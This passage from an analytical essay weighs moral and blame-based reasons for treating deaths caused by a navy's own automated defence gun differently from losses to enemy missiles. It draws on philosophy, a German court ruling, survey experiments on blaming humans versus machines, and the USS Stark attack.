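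Quinn defended the distinction between doing and allowing harm on the ground that a person should have the main say over what others do to his body and his life. If morality let others kill him whenever that did more good, his life would be at their disposal. Quinn held that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, but not that it is never justified, so his view leaves room for counting harm done more heavily without prohibiting it outright.

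Lee doubts that the distinction can excuse a government, because a government has a duty to protect people. In his adaptation of the novel *Sophie's Choice*, a prison guard tells Sophie that if she shoots a prisoner, five children will go free, and if she refuses, they will stay in a camp where they may well die. Perhaps she must refuse if the children are strangers, but if they are her own, she fails in a duty whichever she chooses, and Lee thinks her duty to protect them may be stronger. But he also says that a father is not permitted to kill a stranger to get organs for his five dying children. A duty to protect people therefore doesn't always permit killing for their sake, but it does weaken a government's excuse that it only allowed its sailors to die.

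These examples also involve a known victim who will certainly die, whereas automatic fire spreads a small risk over many people. Suppose the 10,000 people who serve on a fleet's ships are the same people who fly near them. In case A, automation lowers each person's yearly risk of death from 11 in 10,000 to 8 in 10,000. None of them can easily complain that the navy is sacrificing him for others, because he is safer too. But if the extra deaths all fall on passengers in foreign airliners, those passengers bear the added risk without benefiting. Quinn's argument therefore supports giving more weight to outsiders than to the fleet's own people.

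### Counting only consequences

Foot and Quinn treat judgments about particular cases as evidence of what is right. Baron (1994), in *Nonconsequentialist decisions*, thinks those judgments themselves need testing. He argues that people learn to condemn harmful acts more than harmful omissions because the acts are usually more intentional, and that they keep doing so even when the intention is the same.

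Baron instead asks which rules people would have reason to want others to follow if they set aside the moral rules they already hold. He imagines a girl with a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying from a disease. A vaccine would prevent the disease but has a 5 in 10,000 chance of killing her. She should want others to follow a rule that gets her vaccinated, because a rule that forbids only harmful acts would leave her unvaccinated and double her risk. For Baron, the difference between acts and omissions matters only through its effects. If people mind how they die as well as whether they die, that preference counts as an effect. If a navy's sailors would knowingly accept more danger from the enemy to avoid being killed by their own side's guns, the navy would have a reason to respect that preference.

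When Baron presented the argument about the girl's wishes to experimental subjects, most of their omission bias disappeared. Many of them were apparently not defending a principle they had thought through. But they had heard only one side's argument, and might have moved back towards their original view if they had then heard Quinn's.

Baron's standard also assumes that people's goals are the only reason to endorse a moral rule. An opponent who believes in rights that hold regardless of people's goals will reject this assumption. The two sides can still agree about the girl, because she bears both risks and would choose vaccination. They disagree when one group bears the risk and another gets the benefit.

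Ordinary people may see a conflict between groups even where there is none to worry about. In one of Baron's experiments, a vaccine greatly reduced deaths in one group and slightly increased them in another of the same size. No test could show who belonged to which group, so as far as anyone could tell, the vaccine made everybody safer. Many subjects still would not recommend it, and they preferred it when it affected both groups equally, although the total benefit was the same. Quinn's argument gives them little support, because each person would have had good reason to consent.

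### Whether a government can merely allow something

Sunstein and Vermeule (2005), in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, argue that the distinction between acts and omissions has no force for governments, whatever its merits for private people. They assume for the sake of argument, based on one study, that each execution deters about eighteen murders. If that were true, they say, a government without the death penalty would be choosing the deaths of many innocent people. Other scholars strongly dispute the evidence for this deterrent effect.

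Sunstein and Vermeule consider why one might judge private people more leniently for omissions than for harmful acts. Someone who attacks a stranger usually has a worse character than someone who fails to help one. A duty to help everybody would also leave people little freedom to live their own lives. Neither reason applies to an official, who can't complain that protecting citizens interferes with his liberty. A government always has some set of policies in force, so keeping an old law is as much a choice as passing a new one. Sunstein and Vermeule imagine a monarch who makes all the rules about killing and then, when her subjects kill each other, claims a private person's right not to get involved.

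An admiral who says he merely left the gun in manual mode resembles this monarch, because the navy wrote the standing orders. Sunstein and Vermeule also deny that it matters whether anyone can name the victims in advance. On their view, the six people automation would save in case A count fully, even though nobody will ever know who they were.

However, their argument does not settle case A for everyone. They note that most philosophers who forbid killing make an exception when it would prevent enough deaths, and they cite a suggestion that a low threshold might permit killing one person to save ten. Preventing eighteen murders would pass that threshold. In case A, automation saves only two people for each one it kills, so someone who held such a view and applied it to accidental deaths would reject automation.

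Lee agrees that governments can't avoid acting but thinks Sunstein and Vermeule attacked the wrong distinction, because a government that always acts can still either do harm or allow it. Congress repealed the national speed limits in 1995, and a later study attributed 12,545 road deaths over the next decade to the repeal. Sunstein and Vermeule's view seems to imply that the government killed these people, which Lee finds absurd. *Doing, Allowing, and the State* also defends the distinction between doing and allowing harm for governments, and gives the protections of criminal procedure and the prohibition of torture as examples of its importance.

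The best-known reply to Sunstein and Vermeule is Steiker's (2005) *No, Capital Punishment is Not Morally Required*. She accepts that a government is a special kind of moral agent and doesn't object to applying this idea to civil regulation, but she objects to extending it to criminal justice. She argues that an execution is a purposeful killing, while a government that fails to deter a murderer is at most reckless, or knows that some murders will follow. An execution is also a punishment, so it can be unjust in ways that other killings can't. Steiker adds that Sunstein and Vermeule can't explain why a government should not harm a murderer's innocent relatives if that deterred enough murders.

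Steiker's reply does little to help someone who wants to judge own-system failures more harshly. Nobody fires at a friendly pilot on purpose or to punish him. The official who authorises automatic fire has a similar state of mind to the one who keeps manual mode, since the first knows that the gun will probably make some mistakes and the second knows that some missiles will probably get through. Setting rules for a defensive gun is also much closer to regulating a dangerous product than to executing a prisoner, so it is the kind of case where Steiker grants the point about governments. The case for unequal standards therefore has to rest on Lee's distinction, or on something other than the way the deaths come about.

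### Control over one's own weapons

A navy can test its gun, correct the software, train the crew and restrict where ships use automatic mode, but it has no such control over the enemy's missiles. People are generally held to a stricter standard for things under their control. A dog's owner, for example, is more responsible for what his own dog does than for what a stray does, even if he could have chased the stray away.

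But the official in the model controls both losses. He can't stop the enemy from firing, but he can affect whether the missile hits. Sunstein and Vermeule argue similarly that a government is not a bystander to murder, because murderers decide partly in response to its laws. An enemy also responds to defences and may attack more often if ships are easy to hit. The comparison is imperfect, since a foreign armed force doesn't live under the navy's laws, but it is close enough that the enemy's responsibility for the attack doesn't fully excuse the official.

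Control also varies a great deal among own-system failures. The captain in the invented airliner incident knew that his flight data was down, and could have reported it or switched to manual. But if the software has a hidden fault that thorough testing missed, the navy has no more control over the resulting death than over one caused by a missile that evades the gun. Some losses to the enemy are also preventable. If a ship had a working gun that nobody switched on, its officers had a good deal of control over the loss. The argument therefore supports judging preventable losses of both kinds more harshly. It supports judging own-system failures more harshly as a class only if a navy can usually prevent them more easily than losses to the enemy.

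### Blame as an incentive

Even a consequentialist may favour unequal blame if it leads people to prevent more deaths. Baron mentions the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's idea of the "least cost avoider", the party who can prevent a harm most cheaply. In the sale of a faulty car, this is usually the seller, who knows about the fault. When a ship fires on a friendly aircraft by mistake, it is usually the navy or its contractor, because the pilot can do little about the ship's software.

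Suppose the official in case A could connect the gun to a better feed of flight data, which would cut own-system deaths under automation from four a year to one. Getting the feed would require a long budget fight, which he dislikes as much as four units of blame.

| Option | Deaths a year | Cost to the official if r = 1 | Cost to the official if r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | 10 + 1 = 11 | 11 | 13 |
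| Automatic fire as it is | 4 + 4 = 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Automatic fire with better data | 4 + 1 = 5 | 5 + 4 = 9 | 7 + 4 = 11 |

An official with a ratio of 1 avoids the fight for better data and switches the gun to automatic as it is, and eight people die a year. An official with a ratio of 3 gets the better data, and five die. The extra blame saves three lives a year, even though every death counts equally.

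But the official can also avoid blame for mistaken shots by leaving the gun in manual mode. If the better data doesn't exist, or only the contractor can supply it and refuses, the official with a ratio of 3 chooses human approval. The same extra blame then leads to eleven deaths instead of eight. An inquiry could get much of the benefit without the extra deaths by punishing officials who neglect an available precaution, rather than every official whose gun kills someone.

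Incentives can also justify extra blame for losses to the enemy. If crews are slow because they rarely practise, harsher blame for missiles that get through may save more lives than harsher blame for mistaken shots. On this argument, the loss that deserves more blame is the one that effort can reduce more, and that may change as the technology improves.

### Betrayal

The airbag experiments showed that people react strongly when a protective device kills, and there is a moral argument for this reaction. A navy pilot flies near the fleet because he trusts it not to shoot him. If it does, the navy has broken an implicit promise as well as caused a death. Breaking that promise can also have effects that matter to a consequentialist, since pilots who distrust the fleet's guns may stay too far away to help it, and an ally may withhold its aircraft.

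Yet the sailors trusted the fleet too, and a captain breaks that trust by leaving a working gun in manual mode for fear that an inquiry will blame him for a mistaken shot. If a breach of trust makes the pilot's death worse, it also makes the sailors' deaths worse. Anyone who gives the pilot's death extra weight on this ground has to explain why being shot by one's protector is a worse breach than being left unprotected. One answer is that the pilot would have been safe if the navy had done nothing, but this again relies on the distinction between doing and allowing.

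The argument from trust gives most weight to the deaths of the navy's own pilots, whereas Quinn's gives most weight to the deaths of foreign passengers. So the two arguments can't simply be added together to give a large weight to every death caused by the navy's own system.

### The German ruling on hijacked airliners

Germany's highest court has considered whether a state may kill some people in the air to save others. In January 2003, an armed man took a light aircraft and threatened to crash it into the European Central Bank's tower in Frankfurt, but he landed peacefully. Partly in response to this and to the attacks of 11 September 2001, parliament passed an Aviation Security Act, which took effect in 2005. The act allowed the defence minister to order the air force to shoot down an aircraft if someone apparently meant to use it to kill people, but only as a last resort, after warnings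 and attempts to divert it. Six people who often flew challenged this power.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) struck down the provision that let the German military shoot down hijacked planes. Under the constitution's division of powers, the federal government could not use military weapons for disaster relief, and that alone made the provision void in every case. The court also held that killing innocent passengers and crew would violate their right to life and human dignity. They could not escape the hijackers or the state's response, and by killing them to save others, the state would treat them as mere objects.

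The judges rejected several arguments for making an exception. They dismissed the idea that passengers consent, by boarding, to being shot down as an entirely preposterous fiction. They also rejected the argument that the passengers' lives count for less because the passengers would soon die anyway. The constitution protects a life however little of it remains, and the authorities could rarely be sure that the passengers were doomed. A pilots' association had told the court that fighter crews can learn little about what is happening inside a hijacked aircraft, so a minister might give the order to shoot too early and on uncertain facts.

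The judges recognised that the government also had a duty to the people on the ground. They said the state must protect everyone's life from attack, but that it generally has wide discretion over how to do so and may use only constitutional means. The passengers had the same claim to protection. Shooting them down would deny them that protection and also make the state their killer. This reasoning is hard to reconcile with Sunstein and Vermeule's argument, because it treats the deaths a government causes differently from those it fails to prevent, even though the government must choose a policy either way.

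The court ruled differently on aircraft carrying only attackers or nobody at all. Its only objection to shooting these down concerned the division of powers. Attackers can save themselves by turning away or landing, so the judges held them responsible for any remaining uncertainty about their intentions. The drones and missiles that a ship's gun is designed to stop raise even less difficulty.

An automatic gun that mistakes an airliner for a missile falls between these cases. In a 2006 commentary, Lepsius summarises the ruling as a ban on deliberately causing the death of innocent people. In such an accident, the navy doesn't kill the passengers deliberately or as a means of saving the ship, and their deaths save nobody. The ruling's main argument therefore doesn't apply. The ruling would also be hard to extend to a fleet under attack, because the judges were discussing operations outside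 a state of war.

The judges' remarks about falling debris are a closer match. Shooting down an aircraft full of attackers might kill people below, whom nobody meant to harm. The court did not forbid shooting because of this danger, but told the minister to consider it in each case. It also noted advice against shooting when debris would certainly kill or injure people in a densely populated area.

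The passage on uncertainty might still help the airline passengers. The court could assign the risk of error to attackers because they had caused the situation and could end it. Passengers whose aircraft looks like a missile on a screen didn't cause the situation and can't end it, so the risk of misreading the screen should fall on the state that set the gun to fire. This supports a strict duty to identify aircraft and keep flight data working. The ruling doesn't provide a value for w, because the judges banned deliberate killing outright instead of weighing it against the number of people on the ground.

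### A fixed weight and a shifting one

None of these arguments shows how large w should be, but together they make a weight somewhat above 1 defensible. A government could set the weight openly. Criminal courts do something similar by requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt, which reflects the maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer. Lee points out that a government could instead choose a ratio of one to one or a hundred to one. Sunstein and Vermeule also accept the criminal standard, because they think false convictions have much worse consequences than false acquittals. The standard applies to every defendant, and a jury may not relax it because someone else will take the blame for a wrongful conviction.

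Suppose a government has decided that one death caused by its own system counts as 1.5 deaths caused by the enemy. It should adopt the defence in case A, because 6 is more than 1.5 × 3 = 4.5, and reject the one in case B, because 3 is less than 1.5 × 6 = 9. But an official's blame ratio depends on how much of the blame falls on him. If he bears all the blame for machine errors, he may wrongly reject the defence in case A. Once most of that blame moves to the contractor and the operator, he may wrongly adopt the one in case B, even though the gun, the enemy and the expected deaths haven't changed. Someone who believes in unequal standards should therefore object to his decisions as much as the neutral judge does.

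This suggests a test for any official who defends his caution, or his haste, on moral grounds. The test is whether his choice would change if the expected deaths and the victims stayed the same but someone else would be held responsible. If it would, he is applying something other than a moral weight. The same is true if his choice would change when standing orders make automatic fire the default, because neither Foot's distinction nor the argument from trust depends on what the orders are.

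A government may give different weights to different groups of victims if it states its reason in advance and applies it consistently. It might weight foreign passengers more heavily than the fleet's own pilots because the passengers get no benefit from the gun, or less heavily because they never relied on it. Even the argument from trust only removes an addition to the passengers' weight. It does not justify counting a passenger killed by the gun as less than a sailor killed by a missile. An official who expects little blame for killing foreigners, and uses a ratio of 0.3 for them, counts each passenger as less than a third of a sailor.

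## Whether a machine's error costs officials more blame or less

An official who fears his own system's mistakes will turn down a life-saving defence only if he would be blamed heavily for them. Two other views hold that officials automate too much, either because a captain dreads a missile getting through more than a mistaken shot or because an admiral hides behind the software. Both require that the official get fairly little blame for a machine's mistake. Much of this dispute is about s, the share of the blame for a machine's error that reaches the official. Philosophical arguments about the accountability gap can't settle how large s is.

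Psychologists and political scientists have studied this question with survey experiments. Participants read a short story in which a person, a machine or both together cause a death, with a detail varied at random, and then say how much blame each party deserves. The results seem to conflict. Americans blamed a drone operator less the more autonomous his machine was, but they blamed a judge who made a fatal mistake by following an algorithm at least as much as one who made the mistake alone.

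### Operators, commanders and politicians

In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) report three survey experiments on a representative sample of the American public. They varied how much control a machine, rather than a human, had over a drone, and asked respondents how much blame the operator deserved when a mistake killed civilians. Respondents blamed the operator less as the machine's autonomy rose. They also trusted the operator less, while their trust in the system's reliability hardly changed.

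This counts against the idea that operators become moral crumple zones, at least in the public's view. In the earlier example, the operator received eight tenths of the blame for a machine's error and wanted automatic fire off in case A, where it saves three lives a year. If people judge harmful acts three times as harshly as omissions (k = 3), he wants it on once his share falls below two thirds, because his blame ratio is then below 2. In case B, where automation leads to three more deaths, he wants automatic fire only if his share is below a sixth.

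The people above the operator may not get the same reduction in blame. In the survey experiment reported in James Igoe Walsh's *Political accountability and autonomous weapons* (2015), participants still held political and military leaders responsible when the weapons were autonomous, and also held the designers and programmers responsible.

In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024), Markus Kneer and Markus Christen asked people in the United States, Japan and Germany to judge Sparrow's case of an autonomous aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers. Participants were quite willing to hold the machine itself morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans involved. But they also strongly wanted wrongdoing to be punished, which is a problem if Sparrow is right that nobody can fairly be punished for the bombing.

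People who can't punish the culprit may look for a substitute. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) mentions that people vandalised autonomous vehicles after a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. The public can't vandalise a gun on a destroyer, so an official who hopes the machine's error will partly excuse them should also expect pressure on the inquiry to name a person responsible.

### A judge who followed an algorithm

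Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested the fear that officials will use algorithms to avoid blame. In the scenario, a judge gives a repeat drunk driver probation instead of prison, and the driver then drives drunk again, crashes and kills a pedestrian. In one version the judge decides alone. In six others he has advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both, and either follows a recommendation of probation or overrules a recommendation of prison.

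The researchers pooled two American samples, one of 923 people and one of 1,842. Participants rated the judge's blame from 1 to 10, and the researchers rescaled the answers to a range of 0 to 1. Compared with the judge who decided alone, the judge who followed the algorithm received 0.09 more blame (about 0.8 points on the original scale), and the judge who overruled it received about 0.06 more. These effects are small (d ranged from 0.16 to 0.28 across the versions), and there was no clear difference between advice from a person and advice from an algorithm. The advice also did not affect how likely participants were to vote for the judge.

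A second study, with 1,423 new participants, found differences in the same direction but too small to distinguish from zero. The evidence that following an algorithm increases blame is therefore weak, but there is much better evidence that it doesn't reduce blame, since none of the three samples showed a reduction.

Ozer and colleagues suggest that participants thought the judge had abdicated his duty. In the second study, participants who read that he had followed the algorithm were more likely to say he should have relied more on his own judgment, and those who said this blamed him more. This opinion statistically accounted for about 66% of the effect of following the algorithm on blame, but that share is only 0.017 on the 0-to-1 scale, or less than a sixth of a point on the original scale. Participants gave the opinion after learning that a pedestrian had died, so they may have blamed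 the judge first and found the reason afterwards.

The researchers found little support for another of their ideas, that people might expect better decisions from a judge with an algorithm and so blame him more for a bad one. When the judge overruled the algorithm, participants with the most trust in experts blamed him about 33% more than those with the least. A board of inquiry may trust the navy's engineers much more than the average American does, and so may blame a captain more for switching off an automatic gun.

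Judges may expect more protection from blame than the public gives them. Ozer and colleagues cite Albright's study of bail decisions in Kentucky, in which she found that a lenient recommendation from an algorithm made a lenient decision about 50% more likely in marginal cases. She thinks judges believed that part of the blame for a mistake would fall on the recommendation. Officials act on the blame they expect, so a machine can make them bolder even if it does not protect them afterwards.

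The judge's position differs from that of an official with an automatic gun in two ways. He makes the final decision himself, so the arrangement is a form of human approval. The kind of harm also differs, because a third party kills someone the judge failed to protect. In a naval version, the combat system would classify an approaching missile as harmless and the captain would hold fire. The result would be an enemy loss, whereas the civilians in the experiments by Zwald and colleagues died from an own-system failure.

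### Whether blaming the machine relieves the person

Participants in the judge experiment blamed the algorithm for its bad advice but didn't blame the judge any less. This contradicts the model's assumption that blame for a machine's error is a fixed amount that people divide up. *Blaming Humans and Machines* similarly found that people who blamed an AI system more also blamed its developers more.

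In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) ran three studies with 628 people in total, using stories about driving, medicine and military decisions in which a human and a machine acted independently and harm followed. Participants blamed an agent that broke a norm more than one that kept to it, and this difference was the same for humans and machines. In the third study, when participants blamed one agent more, they blamed the other less.

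The independence of the two agents may explain why blame was divided there but not in the courtroom. A judge can decide whether to follow his algorithm, so he is held responsible for its mistake. An admiral who authorises automatic fire has similar authority over the gun. His position also resembles that of the manager in the experiment by Willemsen and colleagues, where participants blamed the manager about as much for a technician's choice as for his own. A contractor who conceals a fault is more like an independent agent, and his misconduct could reduce the admiral's blame.

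Suppose the admiral would receive three units of blame for a death caused by a human gunner, and the contractor is equally at fault when the gun kills someone by itself. If people divide the blame between them, the admiral receives 1.5 units for each death the gun causes. He adopts the defence in case A, because its three deaths bring him 4.5 units of blame, less than the 6 he would receive for rejecting it. If people blame the contractor without blaming the admiral any less, he receives all three units for each death, 9 in total, and rejects the defence.

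Shared control of a car is a better comparison for the operator on watch. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about a car that kills a pedestrian. The car has a main driver and a second driver who can intervene, and either may be a human or a machine. When only the second driver made a mistake, by taking over from a main driver who was on a safe course, participants blamed the second driver more, whether human or machine. In other cases both made mistakes, because the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second failed to intervene. If a human and a machine shared the car in these cases, participants blamed the machine less than the human.

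An operator who watches an automatic gun fire at a friendly helicopter and doesn't stop it is like the driver who fails to step in. The car result fits the moral crumple zone much better than the drone experiments do, perhaps because the person in the car stories makes a mistake of his own, while the operator of a more autonomous drone has less to get wrong.

An earlier preprint of the car research, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), warns that people may learn to drive in a way that shifts blame to the machine, for instance by not trying to correct its mistakes. A gun's operator could do the same. If he expects more trouble for stopping a shot that would have saved the ship than for allowing one that kills a friendly pilot, he will let the gun fire.

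### Machines that hold fire

Officials also have to consider that an automatic gun may fail to stop a missile. People seem to judge such failures more harshly when a machine is responsible than when a person is.

In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (2015), Malle, Scheutz and colleagues ran two online experiments with 316 participants in total. Participants considered a runaway train in a mine that would kill four miners unless a human or a robot diverted it onto a side track, where it would kill one. They expected a robot more strongly than a human to divert the train, and blamed the robot more if it didn't. They blamed the human more for diverting the train than for doing nothing, although most people found the sacrifice acceptable. In the first experiment, 71% called it permissible, according to a later paper by Scheutz and Malle.

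Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, report three more studies in which people blamed robots more for inaction and humans more for action. When they added pictures, the difference appeared for a mechanical-looking robot but not for a humanoid one. A ship's gun does not look humanoid, so the result for the mechanical robot is probably the more relevant one for automated defence.

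The pattern also holds in Japan. The first of two experiments in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) had usable answers from 503 people there. Each read a version of the story in which a repairman or a repair robot either diverted the train or didn't, then rated on a slider how much blame the repairman or robot deserved. Japanese and American participants differed somewhat in the norms they applied to robots, but in both countries people blamed robots more than humans for failing to intervene. Komatsu and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to imagine how a human reached a decision, and to justify it, than to do the same for a robot.

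Some participants refused to blame the robot at all, or blamed its designers instead. In the Japanese experiment 16.3% of those who read about a robot did this, compared with an average of 32.0% in earlier American studies. People can therefore be blamed for a machine's inaction, and if the official is one of them, an automatic defence has to work much better than a human one before he gains by choosing it. In case A, an official with a blame ratio of 1 expects 11 units of blame under human approval, ten for deaths caused by the enemy and one for a death caused by his own system. Automation leaves four deaths of each kind. If each death from an enemy missile that the automatic gun fails to stop brings him m units of blame instead of one, his total is 4m + 4, which is more than 11 once m is above 1.75. He then rejects a defence that saves three lives a year, even though he expects no extra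 blame for mistaken shots.

Once a fleet has automated, the same pattern has the opposite effect. Engineers must decide how certain the software has to be before it fires. If people blame a machine more for holding fire than for firing, engineers and officials will be tempted to set that threshold too low, and the gun will shoot down more friendly aircraft than it should.

The comparison with the mine has a serious weakness, however. A robot that diverts the train kills one person to save four, whereas a gun that misidentifies an airliner as a missile kills the passengers and saves nobody. People who would excuse the robot for acting may therefore have no reason to excuse the gun.

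Malle, Magar and Scheutz (2017), in *AI in the Sky*, put the dilemma in a military setting. A human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI must choose between launching a missile at a terrorist compound, which risks killing a child, and cancelling the strike, which risks a terrorist attack. About 72% of participants were comfortable judging the AI morally, and about half were comfortable judging the drone. More than 80% of these thought launching the missile was right, whichever agent made the decision. But they blamed humans and machines differently, depending on which option the agent chose. The researchers attribute this to people seeing a human pilot, more readily than a machine, as part of a social structure that can justify the decision.

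A navy could try to give its guns the same protection by publishing approved rules for automatic fire, so that people see each shot as the navy's policy, but publishing the rules would also show who was responsible for that policy.

People do not always want machines to save the greatest number. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 participants in total, in which an agent had to rescue either one innocent victim of an accident or two people who had caused it. Participants judged a robot more favourably for rescuing the innocent person. Airline passengers did nothing to cause a fight between a ship and its enemy, so the public may not accept their deaths merely because the gun saved more sailors.

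### Choosing a machine and using one

The judge in the courtroom story used an algorithm, but the story didn't say that he had chosen to have one. An official who authorises automatic fire has made that choice. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) tested whether people judge an outcome differently when a machine, rather than a person, produced it on someone's behalf. They concluded that decision-makers can rid themselves of guilt more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person. This is the best experimental support for the view that machines let officials escape responsibility, because it concerns the decision to delegate.

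An official who chooses an autonomous weapon starts with most of the public opposed to the choice. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023) gave 999 American adults a story about a United Nations-mandated operation against the Boko Haram insurgency in Nigeria, in which a commander could attack a suspected training camp with either a remote-controlled or an autonomous drone. When the story gave no accuracy figures, only 7% preferred the autonomous drone.

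Support for the autonomous drone rose quickly when participants read about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents. The odds of preferring it doubled if the risk was equal for both drones, and rose another tenfold if the risk was modestly higher for the remote-controlled one. Starting from 7%, these changes imply support of roughly 13% and then 60%. A much larger accuracy advantage for the autonomous drone added little more support. A separate sample of 300 people, who saw no figures, guessed on average that the autonomous drone would misidentify its target about 55% of the time and the remote-controlled one about 37%.

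These results measure preference rather than blame, but they suggest how an official might protect himself. Under norm theory, people react more strongly to a weapon's failure if the official chose it when 93% of people would have refused it. If he can produce tests showing that it makes fewer mistakes, he has done what most people would do in his place. A public that expects the machine to fail more than half the time will want to see those tests before it excuses an accident.

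A promise to hold officers accountable has much less effect. One group in the main experiment read that the drones carried equal risk and that military officers would be held accountable for any unlawful killing of civilians. They were no more likely to prefer the autonomous drone than people who read only about the equal risk. In another sample of 1,037 people, 57% thought it would be harder to establish legal accountability for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, and 55% said the same of moral responsibility. These beliefs did not predict which drone they preferred, so officials don't seem to lose much public support for the weapon by leaving accountability unresolved.

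A later experiment suggests that the effect of accuracy isn't limited to Americans. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes the experiment, in which the same three researchers and Anja Dahlmann surveyed people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of misidentifying targets affected support similarly in all four countries. It made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall.

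The person using a machine may view his responsibility differently from those who judge him. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw simulated drone flights on video under time pressure, and felt morally responsible only when they had a meaningful choice. The paper argues that it is unreasonable to hold a person responsible if an AI narrows their options to one suitable action and one unsuitable one. An operator who had nine seconds to stop a launch might agree, but an inquiry with months to review his decision might still hold him responsible because he had a working cut-off switch.

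### Reconciling the results

The main experiments on blame for people differ in several ways at once.

| Experiment | Person judged | Role of the machine | Harm | Blame on the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zwald and colleagues | Drone operator | Takes over more of the control | Weapon kills civilians | Falls as autonomy rises |
| Walsh | Political and military leaders | Selects and attacks targets | Failed missions, civilian deaths | Remains, and programmers share in it |
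| Ozer and colleagues | Judge | Gives advice | Released driver kills a pedestrian | The same or slightly more |
| Awad and colleagues | Driver who shares control | Makes a mistake too | Car kills a pedestrian | More than the machine's |

One explanation is that authority determines blame, so people excuse someone whose task a machine has taken over, but not someone who still has the task or who decided to hand it over. If so, an official keeps most of the blame for an automatic gun, while its operator escapes some of it. This reverses the earlier assumption that the operator bears most of the blame. Suppose the official receives nine tenths and the operator three tenths, with k = 3. The official's ratio is 2.7, so he rejects automatic fire in both cases. The operator's ratio is 0.9, so he wants automatic fire in case A and manual fire in case B, as the neutral judge would.

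The kind of harm could also explain the difference between the operator and the judge. Perhaps people excuse a person when an autonomous weapon kills by mistake, but not when he relies on a machine and fails to stop somebody else from killing. Officials would then receive little blame for a machine's error when the gun shoots down a friendly aircraft, but much more when it lets a missile through. An official who received only a tenth of the blame for mistaken shots, and all of it for missiles that his manual gun missed, would have a ratio of 0.3. He would adopt the defence in case B, which would lose three lives.

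The same experiments therefore support opposite predictions, depending on which difference matters. The explanation based on authority seems better to me, because Walsh's leaders remained responsible when the weapons did the harm. But his leaders and the drone operator appeared in different studies with different stories, so the comparison is weak.

### A machine's error beside an equal enemy loss

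An experiment could separate the two explanations by asking about both losses in otherwise identical stories. None of the experiments above does this, and no published study appears to have compared a defensive machine's mistake with an equal loss to the enemy. Ozer and colleagues acknowledge the problem in their own study. They could ask about a judge who frees a man who then commits a new crime, but not about one who jails a man needlessly, because nobody can know what the jailed man would have done if free.

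A naval story avoids this difficulty, since the dead are known whichever loss occurs. Six people die, either aboard a ship that an enemy missile hits or aboard a friendly helicopter that the ship's gun shoots down. The gun is in either manual or automatic mode, which makes four versions. Each participant reads one version and rates the blame on the operator, the captain, the admiral who set the standing orders and the minister. Researchers can estimate the blame ratio in the model by dividing the admiral's average blame for the helicopter loss in automatic mode by his average blame for the missile loss in manual mode. Comparing these two versions with the other two shows whether automation changes the blame for each kind of loss. Researchers could also vary which mode is the default.

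The experiment would need about 800 people, fewer than Rosendorf and colleagues surveyed. If average blame is about 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 25, then 200 people for each of the four versions would measure a ratio near 1 to within about 0.1. The scale is a greater problem, because if people give the missile an average of 50, the helicopter can't score above 100 and the ratio could never reach 3. Asking participants to set a fine or a length of suspension would leave room for larger differences.

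Such a survey would still share some limits with the existing ones. The participants have no relatives on the ship and nothing to lose, and many barely read the story. Only 39% of participants in the second study of the judge passed its attention check. Most of the research on blame is American, although Komatsu and colleagues also studied Japan, and Kneer and Christen also studied Japan and Germany. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) covers nine countries, but it is about support for military AI, not who should take the blame when it fails.

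Participants also learn from the stories who decided what, but after a real accident the public may hear a lot about the operator and nothing about the civilian official who read the test report and approved the system anyway. People who would blame that official as heavily as participants blamed the judge can't do so if they never hear about him.

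## Which losses have ended careers

A participant in an experiment can only rate blame on a slider, but an officer's superiors can reprimand him, retire him at a lower rank or send him to trial. If officials automate too little because they fear their own system's mistakes, one would expect armed forces to have punished officers more severely for mistaken shots than for missiles that got through. One would expect the opposite if officials automate too much because they dread an undefended attack.

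### USS Stark and USS Vincennes

On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi fighter fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, apparently mistaking it for an Iranian ship. The Stark did not fire a shot, and the attack killed 37 of its sailors and wounded 21.

The USS Stark's Phalanx gun was on stand-by when an Iraqi fighter attacked the ship, according to Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's investigation, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released after a records request. The crew had followed the fighter on radar, but the officer in charge of the combat centre thought it unlikely to attack. The technician who ran the gun's controls had left the room on personal business, another weapons post was empty, and the captain was in his cabin.

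Three days after the attack, Captain Glenn Brindel told reporters that the gun was not normally on automatic because in that mode it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that weren't hostile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. He added that the rules in force treated Iraqi aircraft as friendly. This is the clearest known case of a captain requiring human approval to fire for fear that his own weapon would make a mistake, and then suffering losses in an attack.

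However, the Stark case is weak evidence that fear of blame killed the sailors. Brindel may have worried about the pilots rather than an inquiry. Automatic mode also might not have saved the ship. The Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* reported that the ship had not turned to a position from which the gun could fire at the missiles. Brindel may also have had a third option, since an unnamed source in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark’s Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* said that in either mode a crew could program the gun to look only for objects moving as fast as a rocket.

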